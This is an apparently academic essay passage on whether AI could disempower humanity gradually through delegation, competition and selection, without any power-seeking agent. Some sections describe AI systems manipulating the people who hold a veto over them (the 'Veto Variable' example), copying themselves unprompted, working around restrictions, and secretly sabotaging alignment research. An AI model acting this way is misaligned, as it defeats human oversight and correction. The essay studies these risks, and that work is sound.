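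Sahoo suggests that governments should require people to make some important decisions themselves, even if AI would be faster, because the ability to deliberate fades with disuse. The benefits office could have its staff decide one claim in ten from the file alone. At the old pace of 50 claims a week each, four caseworkers would be needed for those 200 weekly claims. The city would pay four salaries to preserve a skill it might never need, and a neighbouring city that saved the money could charge lower taxes.

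## How competition spreads delegation, and what can stop it

If one city pays four caseworkers to keep up a skill and its neighbour doesn't, the neighbour's lower taxes may attract residents and businesses. The first city may then have to cut those salaries to balance its budget. Even if it never does, more and more of the region's claimants will live where the program decides their claims. Either way, delegation spreads without anyone changing their mind about it.

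The third claim of the distributed route is that competition penalises those who delegate less to AI. One way this can happen is through selection, where organisations differ in how much they delegate and mostly keep their habits, and those that delegate heavily grow faster. If delegating lowers a firm's costs, the firm can cut prices, win customers and reinvest, while its rivals shrink or close. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that companies that insist on strict human oversight could become uncompetitive in this way.

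Selection among states is slower. A country that grows more slowly than its neighbours doesn't go bankrupt and disappear, though it will have less money for its armed forces and less influence in trade negotiations. Among political parties, selection may work against delegation. A party that lets software choose its messages might win more seats, but it will lose seats if enough voters object. Competition therefore spreads delegation only where customers, investors or voters reward the results and don't mind, or don't notice, how an organisation achieved them.

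### How fast selection could work

Suppose that heavy delegators account for a share *x* of all economic activity. Everyone else grows at some rate *g* a year, and the heavy delegators grow at *g* + *s*, so *s* is their growth advantage. The ratio between the two groups then grows as e^(*st*):

*x*/(1 − *x*) = *x*₀/(1 − *x*₀) × e^(*st*)

Here *x*₀ is the share at the start and *t* is the number of years. The rate *g* cancels out, so the result is the same whether the economy as a whole is growing or shrinking.

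If heavy delegators start with 5% of activity, the ratio of their activity to everyone else's is 1 to 19. At 95%, it is 19 to 1, so the ratio has to grow by a factor of 19 × 19 = 361. The natural logarithm of 361 is about 5.9. Dividing by *s* gives about 59 years for *s* = 0.10, about 20 years for *s* = 0.30, and almost three centuries for *s* = 0.02.

The change is also easy to miss at first. With *s* = 0.10, the share rises by half a percentage point in the first year, but by about 2.5 points a year once it is near 50%.

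In this model, only the people who run the first 5% have to approve of delegation. Everyone else could refuse to delegate in their own firms for the whole 59 years, and those firms would become less important. If some of them copied their more successful rivals, the change would be faster. The AI systems need only be useful, and can be as weakly agentic as the program in the benefits office. The process requires people and organisations that respond to incentives, such as customers who buy the cheaper product and investors who prefer the higher return.

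The model leaves out a great deal, including the difference between a share of activity and a share of influence. A few institutions that delegate very little, such as a country's highest court, might be able to overrule all the others, so humanity could have a lot of influence or hardly any when *x* is 95%.

The advantage *s* can also change. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that employers of human workers must pay social security contributions and comply with minimum wages and safety rules, while AI systems bring few equivalent costs. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the law, and a legislature could remove it. If *s* is 0.10 for twenty years and a government then taxes it down to zero, the heavy delegators' share stops rising at about 28%. A higher tax would make the share fall.

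The gains from delegation may also shrink on their own, since organisations will probably delegate the easiest and most profitable tasks first. If *s* starts at 0.10 and halves every ten years, the share never rises above about 18%. If it starts at 0.30 and halves at the same rate, the limit is about 80%. In this model, selection could make delegation nearly universal within a lifetime, but only if the advantage is large and lasts for decades.

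### When everyone can see the harm

Selection can work on organisations that don't understand what is happening, whereas the participants in a race can see the danger and still have a reason to go ahead. Two hostile states might both know that letting AI direct their air defences adds a small chance of accidental war. Each might do it anyway, because it fears losing a deliberate war if only the other side has the faster system.

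*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses an economic version in which the harm is certain. Workers are also customers, so every firm in the model knows that firms as a group will lose sales if they replace workers with AI and nothing makes up for the lost wages.

To see why they automate anyway, suppose ten firms share a market. Replacing a worker saves the employer $30 but removes $35 of spending on the industry's product. The ten firms share that loss equally, so the employer bears only $3.50 of it. Whatever the other nine firms do, the employer is $26.50 better off replacing the worker than keeping them. But if all ten firms replace one worker each, every firm saves $30 and loses $35 in sales, leaving it $5 worse off than if none had.

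More competition makes this worse, because each firm bears a smaller part of the loss it causes. A monopolist would bear all of it, and so would automate only as much as was best for the industry's profits. With Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative figures, firms in a very competitive market automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly.

In the model, only a tax on automation itself removes the problem. In the example with ten firms, the tax would be $31.50 per replaced worker, which is the part of the lost spending that falls on the other nine firms. A voluntary agreement would not hold, because every firm would gain by breaking it. A universal basic income or a tax on profits would not remove the problem either, because neither changes what a firm gains by replacing one more worker.

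The model is about profits, and people in it could become poorer without losing their say in how society develops. It is relevant to the third claim because it shows why warning people may not be enough. A good argument might change what managers do if they are delegating because they haven't thought about the consequences, but managers racing against competitors may accept the argument and keep delegating.

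Either process could be behind recent layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. They also cite news reports that technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025, and that AI was a main reason in over half of the cases. These figures are evidence that firms are replacing people with AI, or at least that they say they are. But we can't tell from them whether the firms that cut the most staff will grow faster, which selection requires.

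### Selection among the AI systems themselves

AI systems compete with one another, as organisations do, and some researchers think this competition will change what the systems are like. The best-known version of the argument is Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can happen outside biology, because it requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. Web browsers, for example, meet these conditions. Chrome spread because people preferred its features, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft's next browser used the same underlying technology as Chrome.

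Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet the conditions as well, with worse results. For example, some companies will tell their systems never to break the law, and less responsible ones will tell them not to get caught. The second instruction leaves a system more options, so systems given it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy them. Hendrycks argues that over many generations the most influential systems will be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others. The systems need not have any selfish intention. A liver fluke makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow may eat them both, but it doesn't want anything in the way a person does.

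*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether selection can change the behaviour of AI systems that don't know they are being selected. The experiment put 20 copies of one language model in a market for arithmetic, where the copies differed only in their written instructions. Each copy started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer it submitted, right or wrong. In one version of the market, it also paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) that it produced. When a copy went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions reworded from those of one of the five most profitable survivors.

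At the start, the copies used about 309 tokens per question, so an average copy lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. After 25 rounds, the average had fallen to 160 tokens. Accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%, because the model needs to write out its working to get such sums right. In another version, tokens were free but a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose to 94%. When the researchers removed copies at random instead, accuracy went from 38% to 67%, but this change was not statistically significant with only ten runs.

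The copies had no memory and received no feedback, and nobody told them the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt. The result is good evidence that competition can make a population of AI systems worse at its job without any of them aiming at anything new. But it depended on a customer who paid full price for wrong answers, and someone who checked the sums would soon have stopped buying. The result is therefore most relevant to work whose quality is hard to measure, as in Christiano's example of the police force.

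The main objection to Hendrycks, made by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?*, centers on the role of the customer. They accept that AI development meets the three conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures when nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. Developers, customers and regulators do choose which AI systems spread, and most of them want helpful, obedient systems. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that this makes AI safe, since an army might breed systems to kill, just as people have bred dogs to fight. They also agree that AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision, could become as dangerous as Hendrycks fears.

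Since then, the dispute has mostly been about how close that is. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour in tests, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay about an earlier paper by the same three researchers, argues that selection by many people with different tastes is still breeding, and that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, but thinks defenders would contain them, as they have contained computer viruses for decades.

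The chess example is weak because, as Boudry points out in his paper with Friederich, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. A system that runs a company's purchasing needs some grasp of both. But the third claim doesn't depend on who is right about selfishness. If Boudry and Friederich are right, people will breed AI systems that are obedient and pleasant to work with. Managers will hand over decisions most readily to such systems, so taming AI could speed up delegation.

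### Resistance

The argument so far assumes that people who dislike delegation do nothing except run their own organisations differently. Jedlička thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment generally make this mistake, extrapolating from present trends as if technology developed by its own logic and society merely received it. He borrows an image from the book *War and Technology*, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

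This image doesn't answer the argument from selection, which holds even if only a few people walk through the door and prosper. Jedlička's more specific points are relevant to it. The harms of delegation give people a reason to organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI, protesters against AI development have gone on hunger strike, and others have tried to corrupt developers' training data. The workers AI threatens are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička can imagine two hostile blocs, one whose income depends on AI and another that has lost its work or autonomy to it.

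People can also change society suddenly because they expect AI to transform the world, perhaps long before it does. Jedlička calls this a *social singularity*. Predictions of disempowerment could then turn out to be wrong because they alarmed people into preventing it. Layoffs that the public blames on AI could have the same effect, even if AI didn't cause them. The cuts at Block could be evidence of delegation and also help start a movement against it.

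Jedlička's other main point is that countries differ, so he expects AI to spread at different speeds and in different ways instead of leading everywhere to the same result. The European Union has stricter AI laws than the United States and a stronger tradition of protecting workers, and China's government has binding rules and tight control over its economy.

These points fit into the model if *s* depends on *x*. Suppose opposition grows as delegation spreads, and steadily reduces the advantage from 0.10 to zero by the time *x* reaches 60%. The share then settles at 60% instead of approaching 100%. But *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason to expect opposition to weaken instead, because strikes and boycotts lose force as employers need fewer people. A protest large enough to change the law when *x* was 20% might achieve nothing at 60%. Much of the disagreement is about whether people's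 willingness to resist grows faster than their means of resisting shrink.

Jedlička's historical examples come from economies that needed many workers, so they can't settle this. They are also mixed evidence for his view. He accepts that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect, and power looms spread anyway. He also grants that today's protests are too small to stop AI from spreading, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any unrest.

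The evidence from business is just as hard to interpret. Figures on how many firms use AI count a bakery that drafts its emails with a chatbot the same as an insurer that lets a program decide every claim, so they greatly overstate *x*. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite an estimate that about 80% of US workers do some tasks that language models could automate. That estimate measures what firms might delegate, and a worker with one such task can still make all the important decisions.

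Political limits can also look more significant than they are. Keeping AI out of a city's classrooms may leave pupils better able to take decisions back one day, but companies still lose nothing by delegating. An election can bring opponents of delegation into office, and a bill can propose a tax on automation or require a person to approve certain decisions. Neither reduces *s* until a law is in force and somebody enforces it. But they do show that voters and politicians can respond before delegation is complete, the kind of feedback Jedlička says the gradual scenarios leave out.

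Aviation is a better precedent for lasting restraint. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. Competition would be less likely to protect human influence. A passenger who picks a careless airline may die in a crash, but someone who buys insurance from a company run by AI gets a cheaper policy, and everyone shares any loss of influence.

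Nuclear power is a closer parallel, because an accident would harm many people who are not the plant's customers. Its safety standards rose for decades, although critics had predicted that competition would erode them. According to Boudry and Friederich, some analysts now think the standards have held the industry back too much. So governments can restrain a profitable technology for a long time even though other countries might gain by using it. Boudry and Friederich say AI may be harder to restrain because nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood ways for a reactor to fail, whereas AI has countless uses and even its designers don't fully understand how it works.

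### How widely and how long resistance must succeed

Defenders of the distributed route can accept nearly everything Jedlička says about conflict and still argue that resistance has to succeed almost everywhere. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, argues that such widespread resistance would be harder to achieve than an agreement to stop developing AI, because nations, firms and individuals would all have to give up something that helps them compete. A rule requiring people to approve important decisions would disadvantage the countries that adopted it. It would also be easy to evade, because a person can approve whatever the AI recommends, as the caseworkers in the benefits office eventually did.

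The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a few holdouts matter. If countries with 90% of the world's economy successfully limit delegation and the holdouts grow faster by *s*, the holdouts produce half of the world's output after 22 years at *s* = 0.10, or after 110 years at *s* = 0.02. Differences between countries, which Jedlička presents as a reason for doubt, could therefore help delegation spread.

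That answer is weaker than it seems, because people in the restrained countries would still have their factories, courts and votes after 22 years, and would have lost only some of their share of a larger total. They could tax imports from the holdouts, which would lower *s*, or refuse to trade with them. Military competition would be harder to ignore, because a country with a much larger economy and faster weapons might be able to dictate terms to them. If relative power decides who keeps any influence, resistance has to be nearly universal. If countries can leave one another alone, a large region that limits delegation would be enough to keep some of humanity's influence, and perhaps most of it.

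Resistance must also last. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population of AI systems in which some use part of their resources to help people and the rest use all of theirs to spread. The helpful systems therefore tend to become less common. People can counter this by repairing the helpful systems first after a breakdown, which may be enough to keep them common.

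Telling the two kinds apart takes effort, however, and everyone benefits whether or not they make it. When the benefits are shared equally, people who don't check do better than those who do, and checking dies out. If those who check also receive some private benefit, checking can survive, but only if enough people already do it. Lo and Zhao also find that restrictions can make helpful systems common for a while, but once the restrictions end, the gains erode unless people still favour those systems. Their results come from equations about imaginary populations, but real regulators face a similar difficulty, because after decades without a disaster they have trouble justifying their budgets.

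In the simpler model of selection, how long a limit lasted has no effect on how fast delegation spreads once it lapses. If a law keeps heavy delegators at 5% for a century and then expires, an advantage of 0.30 brings them to 95% in the next twenty years. A tax that turned the advantage into an equally large disadvantage would bring their share back down to 5% in another twenty. Competition can therefore explain why delegation spreads against most people's wishes, but not why they could never impose that tax.

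## Whether a strong agent is still needed at a later step

People haven't lost their power for good as long as they can still use taxes to reduce delegation to AI. The fourth claim of the distributed route is that they will eventually lose this ability, and that nobody will be able to undo the result. A critic can accept that weakly agentic systems cause the drift but insist that only an agent determined to keep power could make it last. The weak systems might together amount to such an agent, or the new arrangement might need one to defend it. A strong agent might also emerge later, once people are too weak to resist.

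### When the collective has a goal

*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out the conditions that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use to decide whether a group is an agent. By these conditions, an agent must have beliefs (or other states that represent how things are), desires or preferences, and a capacity to process both and act on them, but it does not need a brain.

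In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that firms, courts and states can meet the conditions for agency. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by supposing that it wants profit and has expectations about demand. List thinks that if we need such assumptions to make sense of a group, we have a provisional reason to take them literally. The pedestrians on a street are not an agent in this sense. Neither are striking workers, even though they share an intention and act together, because the agents are still the individual workers.

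A delivery company could run on 500 AI programs. One forecasts demand, another plans routes, and others order vans or set prices. The forecasts go into a shared database, and the board has entered a target of 10% growth a year. When the forecasts change, the programs adjust their orders to keep to the target. The forecasts represent the world, the target gives the company a direction, and the programs act on both. The company therefore meets List's conditions, even if each program is as simple as the tidying robot. Engineers could replace the programs one at a time over several years, and the company would still pursue 10% growth.

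Formal results by List and Pettit show that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose the company opens a new depot only if demand will rise, the site is suitable and the loan is affordable. Three programs vote on each question separately, and each program votes no on a different one. Every question passes by two votes to one, so the company opens the depot, although each program would have voted against opening it if asked directly.

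In principle, a strong agent could therefore consist of weak ones. But a group can meet List's conditions and still be far from a strong agent. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy at every level. List uses the case to argue that a company can be responsible for harm that no individual fully answers for. The company was a group agent but nothing like a maximiser, since a company that strictly maximised its long-run profit would have taken better care of its ships.

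On the other hand, List says that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' model of a self-interested maximiser better than any human does. A company run by AI might fit it even better. In a human company, people carry out every action, and they may object, leave or talk to a journalist. List points out that AI systems, once running, can potentially operate with little or no human input, so a company made of them could lack this restraint.

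A whole market is harder to treat as an agent. Prices carry a lot of information, so a market arguably represents the world, but it is hard to identify anything it wants. If frost destroys a coffee harvest, the price rises and growers elsewhere plant more. Economists can explain this by what the growers want, without assuming that the market wants coffee. The market may still be weakly agentic, because supply tends to recover from many kinds of disturbance, which is roughly what Critch means by a control loop. But a market can't lobby against a proposed tax on automation, while companies and trade associations, which are group agents, can.

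So it matters which collective ends up steering civilisation. A handful of AI-run companies that plan decades ahead would themselves be strong agents, so the distributed route would have become the strong-agent route. But if the outcome is steered by the interaction of thousands of companies with conflicting aims, the critic still has to find a strong agent somewhere else.

### A patchwork of limited systems

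Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first arrive as a *patchwork* of systems, none of which is generally intelligent. They define AGI as AI that can do any task people routinely do. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. The first agent asks the second to search for news and company filings, the third to extract the figures from the filings, and the fourth to analyse the trends using code. The first agent then writes the summary.

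They expect costs to push AI in this direction. The most advanced models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists and software that sends each task to the right one. The network will grow slowly if connecting new agents stays difficult, but if common standards make it easy, the network could become complex faster than anyone can develop safeguards.

Some patchworks would be group agents, such as fully automated firms. Others would resemble financial markets, in which prices combine the knowledge of many participants. Tomašev and colleagues describe a decentralised AGI of this kind as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity. If they are right, a patchwork could do everything people can do without being something that can try to do anything. It would then not count as "capable" under Dung's definition, which applies only to something that can try.

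They also consider a patchwork that hires people for narrow or physical tasks but sets its own objectives. This is much closer to what the critic has in mind, because nobody outside the patchwork gives it a direction. In the financial report example, the objective still comes from whoever wanted the report.

People might not notice when a patchwork of agents becomes generally capable. Tomašev and colleagues think it could happen suddenly, if someone introduces better software for dividing up the work. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging a lot of information.

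*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to examine groups as well as individuals. It models agents that share resources, such as a task queue, and get in one another's way if they all do the same thing. An operator can make the whole system coordinate by improving how the agents communicate, without changing any of them. A safety test of one agent at a time would miss this. The model also suggests that weak agents can manage a simple division of labour, such as a coder and a reviewer, but not a whole organisation.

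AI agents may be easier to organise than people. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents can exchange information very quickly, and that one coordinator could deal with every member directly instead of going through layers of managers. Copies of one model may also have fewer conflicting aims. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which considers how groups of generally intelligent agents might become superintelligent, attributes the collective intelligence of human organisations mainly to parallel work and specialisation, and uniform groups can't get the benefits of specialisation. Copies with different tools and instructions might specialise too, though they would still share their model's flaws.

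### Why corporations haven't taken over

Large corporations are already group agents, and they often seek power. Grace uses this to challenge the original argument by replacing AI systems with corporations. In this version, corporations are goal-directed, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals society would want. One that pursued only revenue could serve its customers well until it had enough influence to harm them. Corporations are also far more capable than any individual, so by the same reasoning they should eventually take control of the future. Hardly anyone expects this, and Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

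Defenders of the argument can reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that corporations are not smart or coherent enough to take over. Grace answers that the original argument must then mention these features, so that it applies to AI systems and not to corporations.

A defender of the view that disempowerment requires a strong agent could argue that a company run by AI might become one. Delegating work to AI takes people out of the company, and the advantages that Tomašev and colleagues describe could make it both smarter and more coherent. The history of human-run corporations would then be a poor guide to how a company behaves once it needs hardly any staff.

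But corporations also face outside limits, such as courts, rivals, tax authorities and armies. When those limits were weak, the East India Company used its own army to rule much of India, until the British government took over in 1858. The company's pursuit of power disempowered a great many people, and it took another strong agent to end its rule, though this did not give those people their power back. An AI-run company would likewise have to overcome or escape the institutions around it, which would be much easier if they had already handed over most of their own decisions.

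### What could stop people from taking power back

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people can deal with gradual losses as they emerge. By the time an AI takeover or a human coup is obvious, it may be too late to respond, and whoever is behind it will fight back. A gradual loss gives people years to study the problem, with better AI to help them, and more reason to fix it as it gets worse.

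Whether time is enough depends on whether the chances of recovery shrink. Suppose people have a 5% chance of taking back control in each decade. The probability that they still haven't done so after *n* decades is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 21% after 300 years and 0.6% after a thousand. Now suppose the chance starts at 5% but halves every decade. The probability that people *never* regain control is then

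(1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.025) × (1 − 0.0125) × … ≈ 0.90

In the first case, recovery is almost certain eventually, though unlikely in any given decade. In the second, the loss is probably permanent, even though the calculation includes no agent working to prevent recovery. A loss can be permanent without such an agent if regaining control keeps getting harder quickly enough.

Dependence on AI could make it harder for people to regain control for some time. If AI programs balance the electricity grid from second to second, switching them off would cause blackouts, and every new service that relies on the grid makes a blackout more harmful. This kind of dependence doesn't require strongly agentic AI, but people can usually replace such systems gradually. It seems more likely that they would keep putting it off. If restoring human control took fifteen years of higher electricity bills, every government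 might leave the job to the next. People who could regain control by accepting those bills, but keep refusing to, arguably still have a realistic means of regaining it, so their disempowerment would not be permanent.

Lost skills are also slow to rebuild, but obedient AI can help. The program in the benefits office could set practice cases for new caseworkers, and a more capable model could explain the rules to them. A weakly agentic system has no reason to refuse. The skills might still disappear for good if nobody wanted to learn them, or if the work had become too complicated for any human.

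People who profit from AI have a reason to defend the arrangement. Company owners can lobby, fund political parties and adapt to each new proposal for reform, and their companies can carry on after they die. This takes strong agency, but the agents are humans and the organisations they control, and some humans stay in power. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that if human labour loses its value, the income will by default go to the people who own capital. Competition wouldn't force them to give that income to AI systems, since an owner could let AI run a business without oversight and still keep the profits. By Bales's standard, humanity is not disenfranchised as long as a few owners still shape civilisation. Their resistance could explain why most people never regain power, but for all of humanity to lose power, the owners would have to lose it too.

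Automated security forces are harder to classify. Rulers have always depended on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd, and obedient machines would remove that risk. While the rulers are giving the orders, they are the strong agents. But suppose the rulers die without successors, and the machines go on guarding data centres and power stations against anyone without a valid pass. The machines might need little more agency to do this than a minefield, which can keep farmers off their land for decades after a war ends.

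However, people can clear minefields, because they can study how the mines work and the mines can't respond. A defence that had to keep out inventive people forever would need to adapt. Weakly agentic software could adapt to some extent. An immune system learns to fight new germs without planning, and security software might similarly learn to block new kinds of sabotage. But such software wouldn't detect a campaign to elect a government that would cut off its electricity. A system that foresaw such a campaign and acted years in advance to prevent it would be a strong agent, because it would be pursuing a long-range goal by whatever means worked.

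An AI system might resist in this way even if its goal were human welfare. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) calls people's power to override an AI system a *veto*. If a system treats its goal and its own competence as settled, the veto has no value to it and is only a risk to its work. Its goal gives it no reason to kill people, but it may have a reason to manipulate the few who hold the veto.

For example, suppose 1,000 people can override a system that looks after the welfare of eight billion, and the system can manipulate them so that they keep their formal authority but never use it. Even if the manipulation destroyed all their welfare, the total would fall by only one eight-millionth. If the system expected to raise the total by a thousandth once nobody could interrupt it, the gain would be 8,000 times the loss. On Clark's simplest assumptions, manipulation would stop being worthwhile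 only if at least a thousandth of the population, or eight million people, could override the system.

A system like this could make the loss permanent, but it would be a strong agent. Clark assumes that it has complete and consistent preferences and maximises expected value, an assumption that excludes the tidying robot. Clark also says it is contested how common such settled goals are. A system that thought its overseers might correct its mistakes would have a reason to preserve their veto.

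Human extinction would be permanent even without a strong agent to maintain it, because nobody would be left to reverse it. The distributed route could therefore be permanent without such an agent if it destroyed something people need to survive, as in Critch's production web. But we would still need an explanation of why people didn't stop the process in time.

These obstacles may matter most in combination. Suppose company owners block reform for fifty years. In that time, the last people who could run a power grid without AI retire, and the AI systems become far more capable. The owners then lose control of their companies too, perhaps because they no longer understand them. By then the chance of recovery might be close to zero and still falling, even if nothing is trying to stop people from regaining control. This is probably the most plausible way for the fourth claim to be true without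 an AI system that seeks power, though it still relies on the human owners acting as strong agents for fifty years.

### Would loyal assistants raise the alarm?

On the distributed route, AI systems may do just what their users want, and most users presumably don't want to lose control of the future. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* bases its most forceful objection on this point. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and dozens of people control them. The paper argues that if these people had truthful and extremely capable assistants, they would learn that they were about to lose power, and the assistants could help them reach an agreement to prevent it.

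An assistant needs good judgement to give such a warning, but it doesn't need strong agency or any ambition of its own. For example, a minister could ask a language model every year whether people could still run the country without AI.

Someone would still have to act on the warning. *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals* compares this to climate change, where scientists have described the consequences in detail but governments have done too little. It also argues that AI advisers would be useless for political manoeuvring until AI was good enough to disempower most people. The comparison shows that knowledge alone isn't enough, but it may understate what AI assistants could do. Unlike climate scientists, an extremely capable assistant could perhaps work out a treaty overnight that every government would sign.

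Loyal advice can also make matters worse. If each of the ten firms in the race to automate asked an honest assistant what it alone should do, every assistant would recommend replacing workers, and all ten firms would end up worse off. To avoid this, the assistants would have to go beyond the question they were asked and propose a tax or a binding agreement.

A binding agreement between countries might be hard to check. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* describes two countries that want their AI systems to guarantee a promise. Each country's AI would need to inspect the code and training data of the other country's AI for hidden instructions. But neither country would allow this, because the inspecting AI might pass on the country's secrets, and nobody has been able to check that AI either.

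People might also choose assistants that don't warn them. The essay tries to build the most convincing case for gradual disempowerment. In one version, customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side. Developers stop selling truthful assistants that make the developers look bad, and governments want AI that justifies their decision to compete. A minority still uses truthful AI, but other people take its warnings as personal attacks.

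The essay considers this scenario coherent but unlikely. AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and this may make it truthful elsewhere. The essay offers a personal guess that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The objection is strongest for the few dozen people at the top, who could pay for honest advice and have the power to use it. It is weaker for everyone else. In the benefits office, for example, the program was loyal to the director, and the claimants had no assistant that could change how the office worked.

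*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long, because people would set millions of AI systems to research the problem. If those systems were well enough aligned, they would make progress, and later systems would be better still. If they were badly misaligned, they might secretly sabotage the work while pretending to be loyal, and people would then face power-seeking AI after all. The author accepts that the systems might neither help much nor sabotage anything, but argues that people would then probably notice the research was failing.

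### Strong agents that arrive later

Even if weakly agentic systems could disempower humanity without help, someone may build strong agents in the meantime. In 2022, Grace imagined that people might mostly want AI that turns inputs into outputs, as an image generator does, and that few systems would try to bring about an outcome. Demand has not followed that pattern. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models could only handle software tasks that took less than three hours. A year later, leading AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They make plans and try something else when an approach fails. Developers have also reported cases of models working around a restriction instead of stopping.

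These systems are much more agentic than the tidying robot, especially in planning, so it has become harder to believe that future AI systems will all be weak agents. But working around a restriction doesn't by itself show a drive for power. In most of the reported cases, the model seems to have been trying to finish an assigned task. Better evidence would be a system that collected money or access it didn't need for its task, kept them for later, and resisted attempts to take them back.

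The reports are still a reason for concern. A system that treats restrictions as obstacles on a one-day task may do the same on a year-long task, where gaining power would more often be useful. Jenner and Treutlein expect something similar when people give AI very hard objectives. It is unclear how far today's behaviour will carry over to such tasks.

If a strong agent did try to take power, people might already have lost much of their ability to resist. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, describe a feedback loop in which a threat weakens a system's ability to respond, which makes it more vulnerable to the same threat. In their example, organised criminals gradually take control of a city by intimidating witnesses, corrupting the police and acquiring a reputation that silences their opponents. They think a takeover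 by misaligned AI would probably involve a similar period, unless one system became overwhelmingly capable very quickly, though they admit they don't have a tight argument for this.

On the distributed route, people have already weakened some of their own defences before any strong agent appears. A strong agent that wanted to control a country's payments, police and electricity would normally have to defeat or deceive thousands of people who understood those systems. If AI programs already ran those systems, and the remaining staff couldn't tell good decisions from bad ones, the agent might only need to gain control of the programs.

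Automation could also make a takeover harder. Software can monitor a payment system all night and detect an intruder that a tired clerk would miss, and nobody can threaten or bribe it. But if every bank used a copy of the same model, a trick that worked on one copy would probably work on the others. So the effect of delegation on security depends on how varied the automated defences are and whether enough people can still notice when they fail.

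Whether a system is "capable" by Dung's definition depends on this too, because whether it would succeed if it tried depends partly on who tries to stop it. A developer might test a system in 2030 and correctly conclude that it couldn't disempower humanity. By 2050, the same system might be able to, without any change to its code, because people had since handed over so much to other AI systems.

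## Whether the reply abandons the original conclusion or strengthens it

Delegation could help Dung's argument by weakening people's defences and so making a takeover easier. Defenders of the distributed route go further and hold that humanity could end up in the condition Dung predicts even if no AI system ever tries to bring it about. Critics can answer that this concedes the objection and changes the subject.

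Both sides could be partly right, because an argument, its conclusion and the probability of the conclusion are different things. Suppose someone argues that a bridge will collapse because its cables are corroded. An engineer finds the cables sound, and the person replies that the foundations are sinking. The argument about the cables still fails, but the conclusion that the bridge will collapse hasn't changed. Its probability now depends on the foundations, and could be higher or lower than the person first thought.

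In Dung's case, the objection is to the premise that some misaligned system will try to disempower humanity. The reply replaces this premise with claims about delegation, competition and recovery. It doesn't repair the premise, because a program that approves loans doesn't start seeking power just because a thousand other programs approve loans too. So if the equivocation objection is sound, Dung's original argument fails even with the reply.

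Critics of such arguments don't usually claim to have shown that the conclusion is false. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail to establish that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, found a similar equivocation on "intelligence" in an older argument. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. They think this requires general intelligence like that of humans, who can reflect on their goals and revise them. Its second premise is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which they accept only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. A chess program can have a great deal of instrumental intelligence without threatening anyone. They reject the argument but grant that badly designed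 or badly used AI could still do very significant damage. Such damage is much less than the end of humanity, though, and a critic may suspect that the distributed route also supports only a weaker conclusion.

### Reasons to think the conclusion has changed

On the narrow reading of Dung's conclusion, AI systems decide how people live, but the distributed route may lead to a world in which nothing does. Other definitions create a similar difficulty. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count humanity as destroyed if it becomes extinct or nearly extinct, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices and control their own destiny. They don't count a world in which AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. By this standard, people who live well but have no say in where civilisation is going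 have arguably survived, so showing that AI will leave people in that position would not show that it will destroy humanity.

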